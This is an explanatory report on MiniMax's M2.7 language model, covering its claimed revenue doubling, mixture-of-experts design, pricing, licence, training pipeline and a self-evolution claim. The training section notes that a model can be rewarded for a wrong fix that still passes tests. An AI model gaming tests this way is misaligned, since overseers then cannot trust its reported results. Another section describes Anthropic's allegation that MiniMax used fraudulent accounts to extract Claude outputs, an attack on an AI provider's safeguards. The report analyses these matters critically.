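# MiniMax's M2.7 model and the doubling of its recurring revenue in spring 2026

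## What MiniMax said in May 2026, and the background needed to judge it

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that trains AI models for language, video, speech and music, and sells access to them to consumers and businesses. On 18 March 2026 it released M2.7, a language model meant mainly for writing software and doing office work. Ten weeks later its co-founder and president, Yun Yeyi, told Bloomberg Television that the company's annualized recurring revenue (ARR), roughly its current sales projected over a year, had more than doubled in two months. Press reports put the new figure at $300 million or more and credited M2.7. That is a very fast rise for a company that took in $79 million in all of 2025, and a single model is an unusually simple explanation for it. Yun gave only part of this account on air, and the rest became public another way.

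### The company and its two lines of revenue

*MiniMax Plunges as Chinese ‘AI Tiger’ Readies Secondary Listing in Shanghai* (Liu, 2026) dates the company's founding to December 2021, while China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) dates it to 2022. MiniMax was about four years old when its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. It raised HK$4.8 billion ($614 million), according to Reuters, and its share price more than doubled on the first day, according to Turing Post. Yan Junjie, another co-founder, is both chairman and chief executive. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists 568 full-time employees, a small staff for a company that trains its own models.

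MiniMax reports its revenue in two lines. The first, "AI-native products", covers the apps that individuals use. The main ones are Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye, where people chat with virtual characters, and Hailuo, which generates video. According to a draft of MiniMax's listing document, these apps earn money from subscriptions, prepaid credits and advertising. The second line, "open platform and other AI-based enterprise services" (enterprise services for short), comes mostly from companies and developers who pay for access to the models and build them into their own software. It also includes custom arrangements and licences for customers who want to run a model on their own systems.

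MiniMax (2026) reported revenue of $79.0 million for 2025. Two-thirds of it, $53.1 million, came from AI-native products, which are consumer apps, and $26.0 million came from enterprise services. More than 70% of the total came from outside China. A language model for coding has little to do with companion chat or video apps. M2.7 does run inside one consumer product, an assistant called MiniMax Agent, but that product earned only about $756,000 in the first nine months of 2025. If M2.7 caused a large jump in sales, most of the jump should therefore appear in enterprise services.

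### Tokens, agents and ARR

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers usually charge by the token. Customers use a model in their own software through an API, an interface that passes the software's requests to the model and records usage for billing. MiniMax books API revenue when a customer sends a request, so this revenue rises and falls closely with usage.

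An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and reading the results. Each step uses tokens, so an agent looking for a bug in a large program may use far more of them than a chatbot answering a question. A company that sells tokens therefore has a strong interest in models that work well as agents. When MiniMax announced M2.7, it pitched the model largely for this kind of work, from debugging live systems to building spreadsheets and slides from company reports.

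A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers set by training, and run it on their own machines, subject to a licence. Anyone running a downloaded copy of M2.7 buys no tokens from MiniMax, so income from the model may not track how much it is used. VentureBeat noted that M2.7 was proprietary at launch, and customers had to go through MiniMax to use it. The weights came out a few weeks later.

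ARR takes revenue over a short recent period and scales it up to a year. A company that sells $25 million worth of services in one month can report an ARR of $300 million, whatever it sold in the previous eleven months. The press often expands the letters as "annual recurring revenue", which makes it sound like a full year's actual revenue. *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026), published by 第一财经 (Yicai), explicitly warns that MiniMax's ARR is a projection from current business and differs from recognized revenue, which is booked in the accounts for a completed period. The word "recurring" can also mislead, because subscriptions to the consumer apps made up only about two-fifths of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. The rest came from advertising, credits, API use and custom work, which recur only if people keep coming back.

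### What Yun said, and what Bloomberg added

The interview went out on May 28, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Eyes Shanghai Listing as China AI Firms Chase Capital* (2026). The host asked how MiniMax could become profitable while the cost of running its models was rising and API prices were under pressure. Yun answered, without giving a dollar figure, that ARR had "more than doubled in past two months", probably beyond the company's own expectations.

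Yun then turned immediately to gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. She said it had doubled over the past year to 25% and that M2.7's own margin was higher. This was the first mention of M2.7 in the conversation, and it came in an answer about profit. A little later, Yun argued that better models lead customers to use more tokens and stay longer. That was a general claim about the business, and it was the closest she came on air to crediting M2.7 with the doubling of recurring revenue.

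Bloomberg's *MiniMax eyes China listing, takes on AI rivals like DeepSeek*, a short news article that appeared in print by 30 May, gives the stronger version. It reports that ARR more than doubled "to at least US$300 million" and beat the company's projection thanks to an influx of M2.7 users. The article attributes all of this to Yun, but she did not make the link to M2.7 in the televised exchange. She may well have told Bloomberg's reporters more than was broadcast. It's also possible that somebody combined her consecutive remarks about ARR and the model. The public record doesn't settle which.

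The $300 million is easier to trace because it seems to have been calculated from two other figures. KrASIA's *MiniMax's ARR tops USD 150 million* reports that management said on the 2 March results call that ARR had passed $150 million in February. Jiemian's *MiniMax says enterprise client base has grown fivefold in six months* cites a company statement, released on the day of the interview, that claimed growth of more than 100% in two months. The article also gives the February figure but does not combine the two. Doubling $150 million gives $300 million, and "at least" is correct because both inputs are "more than" figures.

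Two months before 28 May is late March, but the $150 million figure is from February. If ARR kept rising between February and late March, it doubled from a higher base and was well above $300 million in May. If ARR dipped, the May figure could have been below $300 million, though that seems unlikely given how fast usage was growing. The $300 million is best read as a floor that someone calculated from two disclosures. As far as the reporting shows, MiniMax did not publish it as its own measurement.

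The other accounts from those days do not credit M2.7 with the doubling. Jiemian's summary of the company statement does not mention the model, and Liu repeats the doubling on 1 June without giving a dollar figure or a cause. In its August results, MiniMax attributed the growth of enterprise services to more paying users, more API calls and the uptake of its Token Plan, and the only language model it named in that explanation was M2.7's successor, M3. The Bloomberg sentence may still be right, since a company's president is in a good position to know which model customers are calling, and the two-month window opens about ten days after M2.7 came out. But the causal claim seems to rest on a single line of reported speech, so it deserves only limited weight until other evidence comes in.

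### Three claims that summaries run together

Yun made two other statements about growth in the same interview. Short write-ups tend to mix them with the ARR figure, though they measure different things over different periods.

| What Yun claimed | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ARR more than doubled | Sales at their current pace, in money | Late March to late May 2026 |
| Enterprise customers and developers grew fivefold, to more than 1 million | A count of customers, individual developers among them | Late November 2025 to late May 2026 |
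| Revenue is now "almost" half enterprise, half consumer | Shares of a total she did not state | "Right now", against last year's split |

The customer count starts nearly four months before M2.7 existed, so M2.7 cannot account for all of the growth in customers. Yun spoke of enterprise customers and professional developers together, and China Daily reported both. Bloomberg mentioned only users of "AI-based enterprise services", and Jiemian's headline refers to an "enterprise client base", which suggests a million companies. Many of those customers are individuals, and the count does not show how many of them pay.

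Yun made the half-and-half remark to correct the host, who had said that most of MiniMax's revenue came from consumer apps. She replied that this was last year's number. She didn't specify whether she meant revenue in the latest month, revenue since January, or ARR, which could give quite different splits because the business is changing so quickly.

Yun did not say that a fivefold rise in corporate clients doubled the company's revenue in two months, though the three statements can give that impression when combined.

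### The sequence of events

- **February 2026.** MiniMax releases M2.5, the model before M2.7. ARR passes $150 million during the month.
- **2 March.** The company publishes its 2025 results and discloses the February ARR on the call. It also reports that daily token use of its M2 series of text models in February was more than six times the December level, so demand was already climbing steeply before M2.7.
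- **18 March.** MiniMax releases M2.7, as CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) confirms. Customers can use it through MiniMax Agent, the API and the Coding Plan, a subscription for developers.
- **April.** MiniMax puts the weights of M2.7 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.
- **28 May.** Bloomberg Television's interview with Yun appears, and the company issues its statement. The next day MiniMax signs an agreement with CITIC Securities to prepare a second listing, in Shanghai.
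- **About 1 June.** M3 comes out. Yun had promised it "in a few days", and Caixin's report of 1 June treats it as launched.
- **26 August.** MiniMax publishes results for the first half of 2026, with revenue of $116.6 million. The figures are unaudited, though the accounting firm Ernst & Young reviewed them. On the results call, 第一财经 reported, Yan put ARR for August above $800 million.

M2.7 was thus the company's newest language model for about eleven weeks, and the two months in which recurring revenue doubled fall entirely within them. This timing supports the credit M2.7 received. The later figures are hard to use as a test because they also cover time outside those eleven weeks. The total for the first half of 2026 combines about eleven weeks before M2.7, eleven weeks with it as the newest model and a month of M3. By August, M3 had been on sale for most of the summer.

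### What a judge of the claim has to find out

We first need to know how M2.7 is built and what it costs to run, because these affect whether MiniMax could offer it cheaply enough to attract a rush of customers and still earn something on each token. MiniMax also advertised M2.7 as having taken part in its own development, so we need to ask how much of that work the model did and how much researchers did. We also need to know whether its test scores are good enough, and measured fairly enough, to have given developers with other models to choose from a reason to switch.

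The next questions are whether ARR doubled and whether the accounts MiniMax published in August are consistent with a figure of $300 million in May. If ARR did double, we need to know whether the growth came from large companies, individual programmers or users of the consumer apps. Only then is it worth asking how much of the increase came from M2.7, because M2.5, MiniMax's other products and wider demand for agents could also have contributed in the same weeks. The last question, which the host started from, is whether selling this much more brings the company any closer to a profit.

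## How M2.7 is built, and what it costs to run

M2.7 has the same basic design as M2, which MiniMax released in October 2025. The two models differ mostly in their later training, so *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's technical report on the family, also explains how M2.7 works. Both models have a very large number of parameters but use only a small share of them for each token. This keeps computing costs low enough for MiniMax to charge a small fraction of what American companies charged for their best models.

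### One token's path through the model

M2.7 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It turns each token into a list of 3,072 numbers and passes the list through 62 layers, each of which adjusts the numbers in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, which can include the noun that a word like "it" stands for. The second, the feed-forward step, uses only the token's own list. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each of the 200,064 tokens in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

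The saving comes from the feed-forward step. In an ordinary transformer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has 256 small feed-forward networks, called experts. A small routing network scores all of them for each token, and only the eight with the highest scores process the token. Any division of labour among the experts develops during training, as nobody assigns them subjects.

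SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, a page of technical data from a chip research firm, lists the dimensions needed to calculate how the model's parameters are distributed. Each expert has about 14 million parameters, so the 256 experts in each of 62 layers hold roughly 225 billion of the model's 229.9 billion. One token uses eight experts per layer, or 7.0 billion parameters, plus about 2.7 billion for attention. Adding the small routing networks gives the 9.8 billion "active" parameters that MiniMax reports, about 4% of the total.

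Each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. M2.7 therefore does about 20 billion operations per token, while a model of the same size that used all its parameters would do about 460 billion. Attention adds more computation when the text is long.

The server still has to keep the whole model in memory, because the next token may need a different set of eight experts. A busy server also handles tokens from many users at once, so nearly all the experts are in use at any moment. MiniMax stores most parameters in one byte each, so the 228.7 billion in the released files take up about 229 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia's page for MiniMax M2.7 lists four of them as the test hardware.

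Those four chips cost the same whether they serve one customer or a hundred. A provider with steady demand can therefore run M2.7 much more cheaply per token than a company that downloads it for occasional use. More customers would also lower MiniMax's cost per token, at least until the chips reached capacity.

MiniMax tested its choice of many small experts by comparing two small models, each with 17.8 billion parameters in total and 2 billion active. One had 32 experts per layer and used two, and the other had 128 smaller ones and used eight. The model with more experts scored 24.1 against 19.6 on a mathematics test and 32.5 against 29.7 on a programming test. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the difference was 0.4 points. Both models are less than a tenth of M2.7's size, so the result supports the choice but doesn't show how much M2.7 gained from it.

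### Why MiniMax kept full attention

M2.7's attention step is less efficient. It uses full attention, in which the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total computation for this step grows with the square of the text's length. The model also stores data about every earlier token in memory. Using the model dimensions SemiAnalysis gives, this data takes up about 250 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, or 52 gigabytes for a text of the maximum length, 204,800 tokens. One very long agent session could fill more than half of an H100 GPU's memory.

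Sliding-window attention takes less compute than full attention because the model uses only the most recent stretch of text. Developers usually mix the two, so that some layers or parts of layers still cover the whole text. MiniMax's earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, used a different mixture, combining full attention with another kind that takes less compute. It seemed to match full attention on standard tests, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that links several facts.

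For M2, MiniMax tried many mixtures of sliding-window and full attention, and trained them on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The scores below are selected from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. MiniMax measured the first five rows before fine-tuning the models on example tasks, and the last three after.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, common-words task, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
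| RULER, common-words task, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, multiple-query task, 128K tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| MTOB, translating with the help of material in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-bench, retail customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |

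RULER tests how well a model finds information in long texts. Full attention and sliding-window attention tie at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 the sliding-window version falls 18 points behind on the common-words task. It does about as well as full attention on general knowledge and better on some of the shorter agent tasks, such as retail customer service. Full attention therefore helps mainly with long texts, which coding agents produce because every file they read and every command they run adds to what the model has to keep track of.

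The comparison measures quality but not the computing that sliding windows would have saved, so it can't show whether full attention was the better choice overall. MiniMax also chose full attention because the software for more efficient kinds was less mature and lacked built-in support for caching, the reuse of work already done on earlier text. Agent tasks depend heavily on caching, as the prices below show. But MiniMax expects more efficient attention to become more relevant as texts get longer.

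### Drafting tokens ahead

A language model normally produces one token per pass through its layers. On each pass the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. M2.7 produces more tokens per pass by predicting upcoming tokens in advance.

M2.7 has three small extra modules that draft the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the drafts in a single pass. It keeps the drafts before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own token, and discards the rest. If all three drafts are right, one pass yields four tokens, the three drafts plus one from the main model. If the first is wrong, the pass still yields one token, and the main loss is the computation spent on the drafts. The quality of the text is the same as without drafting because the main model accepts or generates every token.

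MiniMax first trained M2 with one such module and added the other two late in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. It copied the modules' starting weights from the main model, because modules that started with random weights learned more slowly and temporarily made the main model worse. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that drafting raises throughput but gives no figure. The gain also depends on the text, since predictable code is easier to guess than an unusual argument.

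MiniMax sells M2.7 in a standard version and a "highspeed" version, which it says gives identical results faster. A reseller's page, *MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed* (2026), lists about 100 tokens a second for highspeed and 60 for standard. Measured speeds were lower. Three days after the release, Price Per Token (2026), a site that tracks model prices, listed M2.7 at 43 tokens a second. By autumn, Vercel's *MiniMax M2.7 High Speed* showed 48 for standard and 45 for highspeed, based on live traffic through a service that passes requests on to model providers. Highspeed cost twice as much there.

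### What customers pay

The price table in MiniMax's *Pay as You Go* dates from after M3 came out, but its M2.7 prices match those from launch. VentureBeat reported the same input and output prices on the day of release, and Price Per Token listed all three main prices on 21 March. All prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
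| M2.7 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 1.20 |
| M2.7 highspeed | 0.60 | 0.06 | 2.40 |

Cached input matters for agents because they call the model many times during a task, and each call resends the instructions, the files the agent has read and the results of earlier steps. Most of that text is the same as in the previous call, so MiniMax reuses its earlier processing of the repeated part and charges a fifth of the normal price for it.

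Suppose an agent fixes a bug over 40 calls, with an average of 50,000 tokens of input per call. That makes 2 million input tokens, of which we can assume 1.8 million are repeats. The agent also writes 50,000 tokens of its own. On M2.7 the bill is:

- **Cached input:** 1.8 million tokens at $0.06 per million, or $0.108.
- **Fresh input:** 0.2 million tokens at $0.30 per million, or $0.060.
- **Output:** 0.05 million tokens at $1.20 per million, or $0.060.

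The total is about $0.23. MiniMax also lists a price of $0.375 per million tokens for writing text into the cache. If it charged that price for the fresh input instead of the normal one, the total would be about $0.24.

Nearly half of this bill is for cached input, the one price that differs between M2.5 and M2.7. The same task on M2.5 comes to about $0.17, so a customer who moved this kind of work to M2.7 paid nearly a third more for the same number of tokens, assuming that M2.5's cached price in March was the $0.03 that MiniMax lists now. VentureBeat reported that the two models cost the same, but that was true only of fresh input and output. Some of the growth in revenue could therefore have come from the higher price, without any new customers. The two models share an architecture, so M2.7 should have cost MiniMax about the same to run, and the higher price would help explain Yun's remark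 that M2.7 had a better gross margin than the company as a whole.

Going from $150 million to $300 million in ARR means an extra $12.5 million in revenue a month. If all of that came from tasks like this one at list price, customers would have had to run about 55 million more of them each month.

Many customers don't pay by the token, though. VentureBeat listed subscriptions to MiniMax's Token Plan starting at $10 a month, for 1,500 requests every five hours. At API prices, $10 would buy 44 of our bug fixes, which a subscriber using the full allowance could finish in about six hours. Few people use a model that heavily, but subscribers' token use can grow a lot without bringing in more money.

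### How the price compares

Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, was one of the leading models in March 2026. CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* (2026), citing the company WaveSpeed AI, puts M2.7's price at roughly one-fiftieth of Opus 4.6's for input and one-sixtieth for output. At those ratios, Opus 4.6 would cost about $15 per million input tokens and $72 per million output tokens. Those figures are close to the prices of an older model, Opus 4.1, which Anthropic sold at $15 and $75. Anthropic's list prices for Opus 4.6 were $5 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output.

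At those prices the bug fix costs $0.90 for cached input, $1.00 for fresh input and $1.25 for output, or $3.15 in all, about 14 times the price on M2.7. The gap is much smaller than CIW's, but a developer who runs agents all day would still notice it. This comparison assumes that both models need the same number of tokens, but a model that makes more mistakes will need more attempts.

A comparison in VentureBeat avoids this assumption because it is based on what each model actually used on the same set of tests. Running the tests cost $176 on M2.7, compared with $371 on Kimi K2.5 and $547 on GLM-5, which are also Chinese models. VentureBeat described GLM-5 as about equally capable. So M2.7 was also cheap compared with its closest rivals. That matters more for explaining a rush of customers, because developers who wanted a low price could already choose other Chinese models.

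MiniMax's prices were also well above the cost of the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* estimates the cost of serving requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. On Nvidia's H200 chip, a million tokens cost $0.10 if each user gets 34 tokens a second, $0.14 at 56 and $0.20 at 78. Higher speeds cost more because fewer users can share a chip. Without caching, MiniMax's standard price for the same mix of tokens works out at $0.40 per million, two to four times the hardware cost.

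This estimate is favourable because it uses the hourly cost of chips to a very large company that owns them, and a company that rents its chips would pay more. It also leaves out training, staff and the time that servers sit idle. Still, it suggests that MiniMax could price M2.7 cheaply without selling it for less than it cost to run.

### Who may run the downloaded weights

MiniMax put M2.7's weights on Hugging Face on 11 April, according to Nvidia's page, so other people and companies could download and run the model for most of the two months in which ARR doubled.

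With M2.5, this would have seriously reduced MiniMax's income, because the company had released that model under a royalty-free licence. M2.7's licence is much stricter. Any commercial use is "prohibited without obtaining a separate, prior written authorization from MiniMax" (MiniMax, 2026). Commercial use is defined to include charging for a product that relies on the model, selling API access to it and deploying a modified version for a commercial purpose. Other hosts therefore can't lawfully sell M2.7 without MiniMax's permission.

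Individuals can run the model for free for personal use, including coding and building applications. Non-profit organizations, universities and researchers can use it for non-commercial research and teaching. The clause that grants these rights is missing from a copy of the licence that a user pasted into a Hugging Face discussion, so MiniMax seems to have added it later. People in that discussion complained that even a hobbyist's bug fix might violate the licence if a company later used the code.

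Ryan Lee of MiniMax defended the release in the same discussion. Lee wrote that there had been "real internal disagreement" over releasing the weights at all, and that companies would not necessarily have to pay but did have to ask. One user quoted an explanation that the commercial terms had changed because some hosts had been serving badly compressed or wrongly configured copies under MiniMax's name, and users blamed MiniMax for the poor results. That may well be true, but the licence also protects MiniMax's sales, and Lee described it as an attempt to balance openness with "business sustainability".

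Nvidia's page describes M2.7 as ready for commercial use and lists a "Modified MIT License", which would normally allow such use. Lee admitted that MiniMax had first used that label and called it a poor choice. Nvidia probably copied the label before MiniMax changed it. A company that relied on Nvidia's summary could easily get the terms wrong.

Other companies also sold M2.7. In autumn, Vercel listed GMI Cloud and Novita as hosts alongside MiniMax, with prices starting at $0.21 for input and $0.84 for output, 30% below MiniMax's own. Alibaba Cloud lists the model at 2.1 and 8.4 yuan, close to MiniMax's own prices when converted to dollars. The hosts' payments to MiniMax, if any, don't appear to be public. MiniMax might take a share of their sales, charge a flat fee or let some of them sell the model without paying, and each arrangement would affect its revenue differently. The licence lets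 MiniMax demand payment from anyone who sells M2.7, but a customer who moves to another host may still be worth much less to it than one who buys tokens directly.

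## How M2.7 was trained, and how far it helped to train itself

M2.7 has the same architecture as M2, so its advantage over M2 has to come from training. For pre-training, MiniMax used 29.2 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, and lengthened the texts in stages from 8,000 tokens to 192,000. After pre-training, a model can continue a piece of code very well, but it has never run a program, read the error and tried again. To learn that, it needs practice tasks and an automatic way to score each attempt. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* links the largest gains between M2 and M2.7 to new kinds of practice task. MiniMax also claims that M2.7 did part of the development work itself, and the launch post has "self-evolution" in its title.

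### From a merged GitHub change to a training task

Programmers on GitHub propose changes as pull requests, which usually contain a description of the problem, the edited lines and some tests. A project's maintainers merge the changes they accept. MiniMax collected merged pull requests that came with relevant tests, from public projects whose licences allow reuse.

Suppose a calendar library crashes on 29 February, and a merged pull request fixed the crash and added a test for that date. MiniMax turns it into a task in four steps:

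1. An agent writes instructions for building a container, a sealed environment with the right compiler and libraries for running the project. It tries them out, reads the errors and corrects them until the build works. This is hardest for languages such as Java, Rust and C++, where many versions have to match.
2. MiniMax picks out the tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new, here the leap-day test, and those that pass on both. The task is valid only if the original programmer's fix passes all of them.
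3. A model checks that the description and the tests ask for the same thing, and adds missing details. Otherwise the tests could require something that the description never mentions.
4. In training, M2.7 receives the old code and the description, works on the bug inside the container, and earns a reward according to the tests.

The library's older tests matter because the model could otherwise fix leap days in a way that breaks every other date. Changes that aren't bug fixes need other rewards. For a new feature, MiniMax uses the tests that were added with it, and for a speed improvement it looks for tests that show a stable difference in running time. It also makes several tasks from one change, for instance by adding more bugs or asking the model to write the leap-day test instead of the fix.

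The resulting tasks cover more than ten programming languages. MiniMax doesn't say how many tasks there are or estimate how often a wrong fix passes the tests. That error rate matters because the training rewards a wrong fix that passes as much as a right one.

A similar process turns questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, into command-line tasks. The original questions often reveal file names or the expected output, so MiniMax removes these hints and favours the versions that models fail most often.

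### Checking an app by using it

A model that builds an app from scratch has no existing tests to pass, and reading the code doesn't show whether the app works. MiniMax therefore has another agent install and use the finished app. Engineers write a checklist, and the agent marks each item pass or fail, with evidence.

If the model has built a to-do list app, the checking agent starts by installing it and loading the page. An app that doesn't run is rejected immediately. The agent then controls a web browser to add an item, tick it off and see whether the list changes. It also judges the layout and colours, which is much more subjective. MiniMax uses the share of checks passed to decide which attempts to keep for training.

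Engineers also correct bad habits through the instructions they give the model. For example, earlier models put the same template-like gradient backgrounds on everything. The engineers wrote detailed design rules, had the model build apps with those rules in its instructions, and then removed some of the rules from the training text. This teaches the model to produce the better design without being told to.

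To train M2.7 for office work, MiniMax selected tasks from GDPval, a public set of professional tasks from OpenAI, and generated many more based on them. It then reported M2.7's score on a version of GDPval. That score may overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar office work, since some of its training tasks came from the same set.

### Worked examples from unnamed teachers

Before the model practises by trial and error, MiniMax trains it on worked examples, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. An example for an agent contains a whole attempt at a task, in which reasoning alternates with actions and their results. MiniMax generates many attempts and keeps the ones that score well. It also lets the model see its earlier reasoning at every later step, because the model did worse on agent tests without it.

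For web research, office work, finance and slides, MiniMax took these examples from "a rotating set of strong teacher models", which it doesn't name. This is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains another model, the student, to reproduce them. The student trains on a successful series of steps from the start, so it doesn't have to find one by luck. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

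The teachers could be MiniMax's own models, openly available ones or competitors' commercial products. NVIDIA's page for M2.7 lists the collection of training data as "Undisclosed".

Anthropic had already accused MiniMax of using Claude models in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, about three weeks before M2.7 came out, describes campaigns by MiniMax and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The three companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and says they targeted agentic coding and tool use.

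Anthropic says it recognized MiniMax from data attached to the requests and from the infrastructure behind them, and that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. It also says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's post doesn't include the records an outsider would need to check these claims.

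The post doesn't name the model MiniMax was training either. Anthropic writes that it detected the campaign before that model's release and could follow it through to launch, so the model must have been out by 23 February. That rules out M2.7 and fits M2.5, which MiniMax released the same month. M2.7 may still have benefited, because a developer can reuse examples collected for one model to train the next.

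MiniMax certainly had some access to Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China, because it published test scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 that it had measured on its own systems. But testing would explain only a little of the alleged 13 million exchanges. A test with 1,000 tasks, run four times at 50 calls per task, makes 200,000 exchanges if each call counts as one. MiniMax would have had to run 65 such tests to reach 13 million.

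Anthropic competes with MiniMax, and it used the same post to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The technology news site TechInformed quoted Erik Cambria, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, as saying the line between legitimate use and exploitation is "often blurry". None of the three accused companies had responded when that article appeared, and MiniMax doesn't seem to have replied since.

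China's commerce ministry came closest to answering in the summer. It rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But the ministry was responding to accusations about Moonshot.

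Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, also accuses MiniMax of using a shell company to resell access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but none of MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to save the customers' exchanges and train on them. That's plausible, but MiniMax could also have resold access simply to make money. Anthropic gives no count of exchanges for MiniMax, though it does for several other companies, and no date that would connect the service with M2.7.

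Anthropic's February accusation deserves to be taken seriously, but no public evidence shows that Claude was one of M2.7's teacher models. The two companies' descriptions also overlap only in part, since MiniMax mentions teacher models for research and office work, while Anthropic describes traffic about coding and tools. If Claude was a teacher model, MiniMax got some of M2.7's ability for far less than it would have cost to develop, and might struggle to do so again once Anthropic closes the user accounts involved.

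### Learning by trial and error

A model trained on worked examples learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices from its better attempts. MiniMax built a system called Forge to train agents this way.

An agent in Forge sends its requests to the model through a gateway, much as a customer's software uses an API. Forge records the requests and the model's replies, and it needs no other information about the agent. MiniMax could therefore train the model inside hundreds of scaffolds, including ones whose inner workings Forge has no access to. Developers often run a model in another company's coding tools, so this variety probably made M2.7 easier to switch to.

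For each task *q*, the model makes a group of *G* attempts. Training then changes the model's weights, θ, to increase this quantity, which MiniMax calls CISPO, for "clipped importance sampling policy optimization":

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\mathrm{sg}(\hat r_{i,t})\,\hat A_{i,t}\,\log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right]$$

Here $o_{i,t}$ is token *t* in attempt *i*, and $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in that attempt. The last factor is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives this token, given the task and everything before it. The fraction in front turns the sum into an average per token, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tasks.

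The advantage, $\hat A_{i,t}$, is the reward the attempt earned from that token onwards, minus a baseline for the attempt. Increasing *J* makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The remaining factor corrects for delay. By the time an attempt reaches the training step, the model may have changed since it generated that attempt, so CISPO compares the token's probability now with its probability then:

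$$\hat r_{i,t}=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\;0,\;1+\epsilon\right)$$

If a token had a 10% probability when the model wrote it and has 30% now, the ratio is 3, but "clip" cuts it to the upper limit, which would be 1.2 if ε were 0.2. (MiniMax doesn't give its value.) If the probability has fallen to 1%, the ratio is 0.1 and the token counts for a tenth as much. The lower limit of zero has no effect, because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. The "sg" makes the training software treat the ratio as a fixed number, so the ratio affects only the size of each adjustment.

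In PPO, an older and widely used method, a token from a good attempt drops out of the update once its probability has risen past the limit. CISPO keeps the token but limits its influence. This should let the model learn from more of each attempt without changing too abruptly, though MiniMax reports no experiment comparing the two methods on the M2 models.

The rewards themselves have three parts:

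$$r_t=\alpha\, r_t^{\text{process}}+\beta\, r_t^{\text{speed}}+r_t^{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, performance, rewards getting the task right. But an attempt can contain thousands of actions, and the final result reveals little about which ones helped. The process term therefore scores behaviour along the way, with penalties for mixing languages or writing a malformed tool request. The speed term compares the time an attempt took with a reference time and gives a higher reward for faster work. The coefficients α and β set how much process and speed count relative to performance.

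The speed reward measures elapsed time, so it encourages the model to do things in parallel, such as opening five files at once. Two sub-agents working in parallel may finish sooner than one, but customers pay for the tokens both use.

Attempts take anywhere from seconds to hours, which makes it hard to keep the training hardware busy. If Forge used attempts in the order they started, one slow attempt would hold up the rest. If it used whichever finished first, early training would consist mostly of short, easy tasks and the hard ones would pile up at the end, which makes learning unstable. As a compromise, MiniMax lets Forge use any finished attempt within a window at the front of the queue. If the window covers 30% of the queue and 1,000 attempts are waiting, Forge can use any finished attempt among the first 300. Attempt 301 has to wait until the oldest attempts have been used, even if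 it finished long ago.

Reprocessing the text that agents resend with every request would also waste computation in training. If an agent makes 40 requests and each adds 2,000 tokens, the requests contain 1.64 million tokens, but only 80,000 of them are distinct. Forge merges the requests into a tree and processes each shared beginning once. The result is mathematically the same as processing every request separately, because later text can't affect the model's calculations for earlier text. MiniMax reports that merging made training up to 40 times faster, but gives no typical figure.

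MiniMax mixes reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks throughout this stage, because a model trained only on agent tasks can lose its other skills. Later rounds contain more coding and agent work, longer texts and harder problems.

### 30% to 50% of a research workflow

MiniMax has so far published three examples of "self-evolution", in which M2.7 assisted researchers, adjusted the software around a model, or trained small models for competitions. The term suggests a model that trains a better version of itself without human involvement, but MiniMax says it expects full autonomy in the future.

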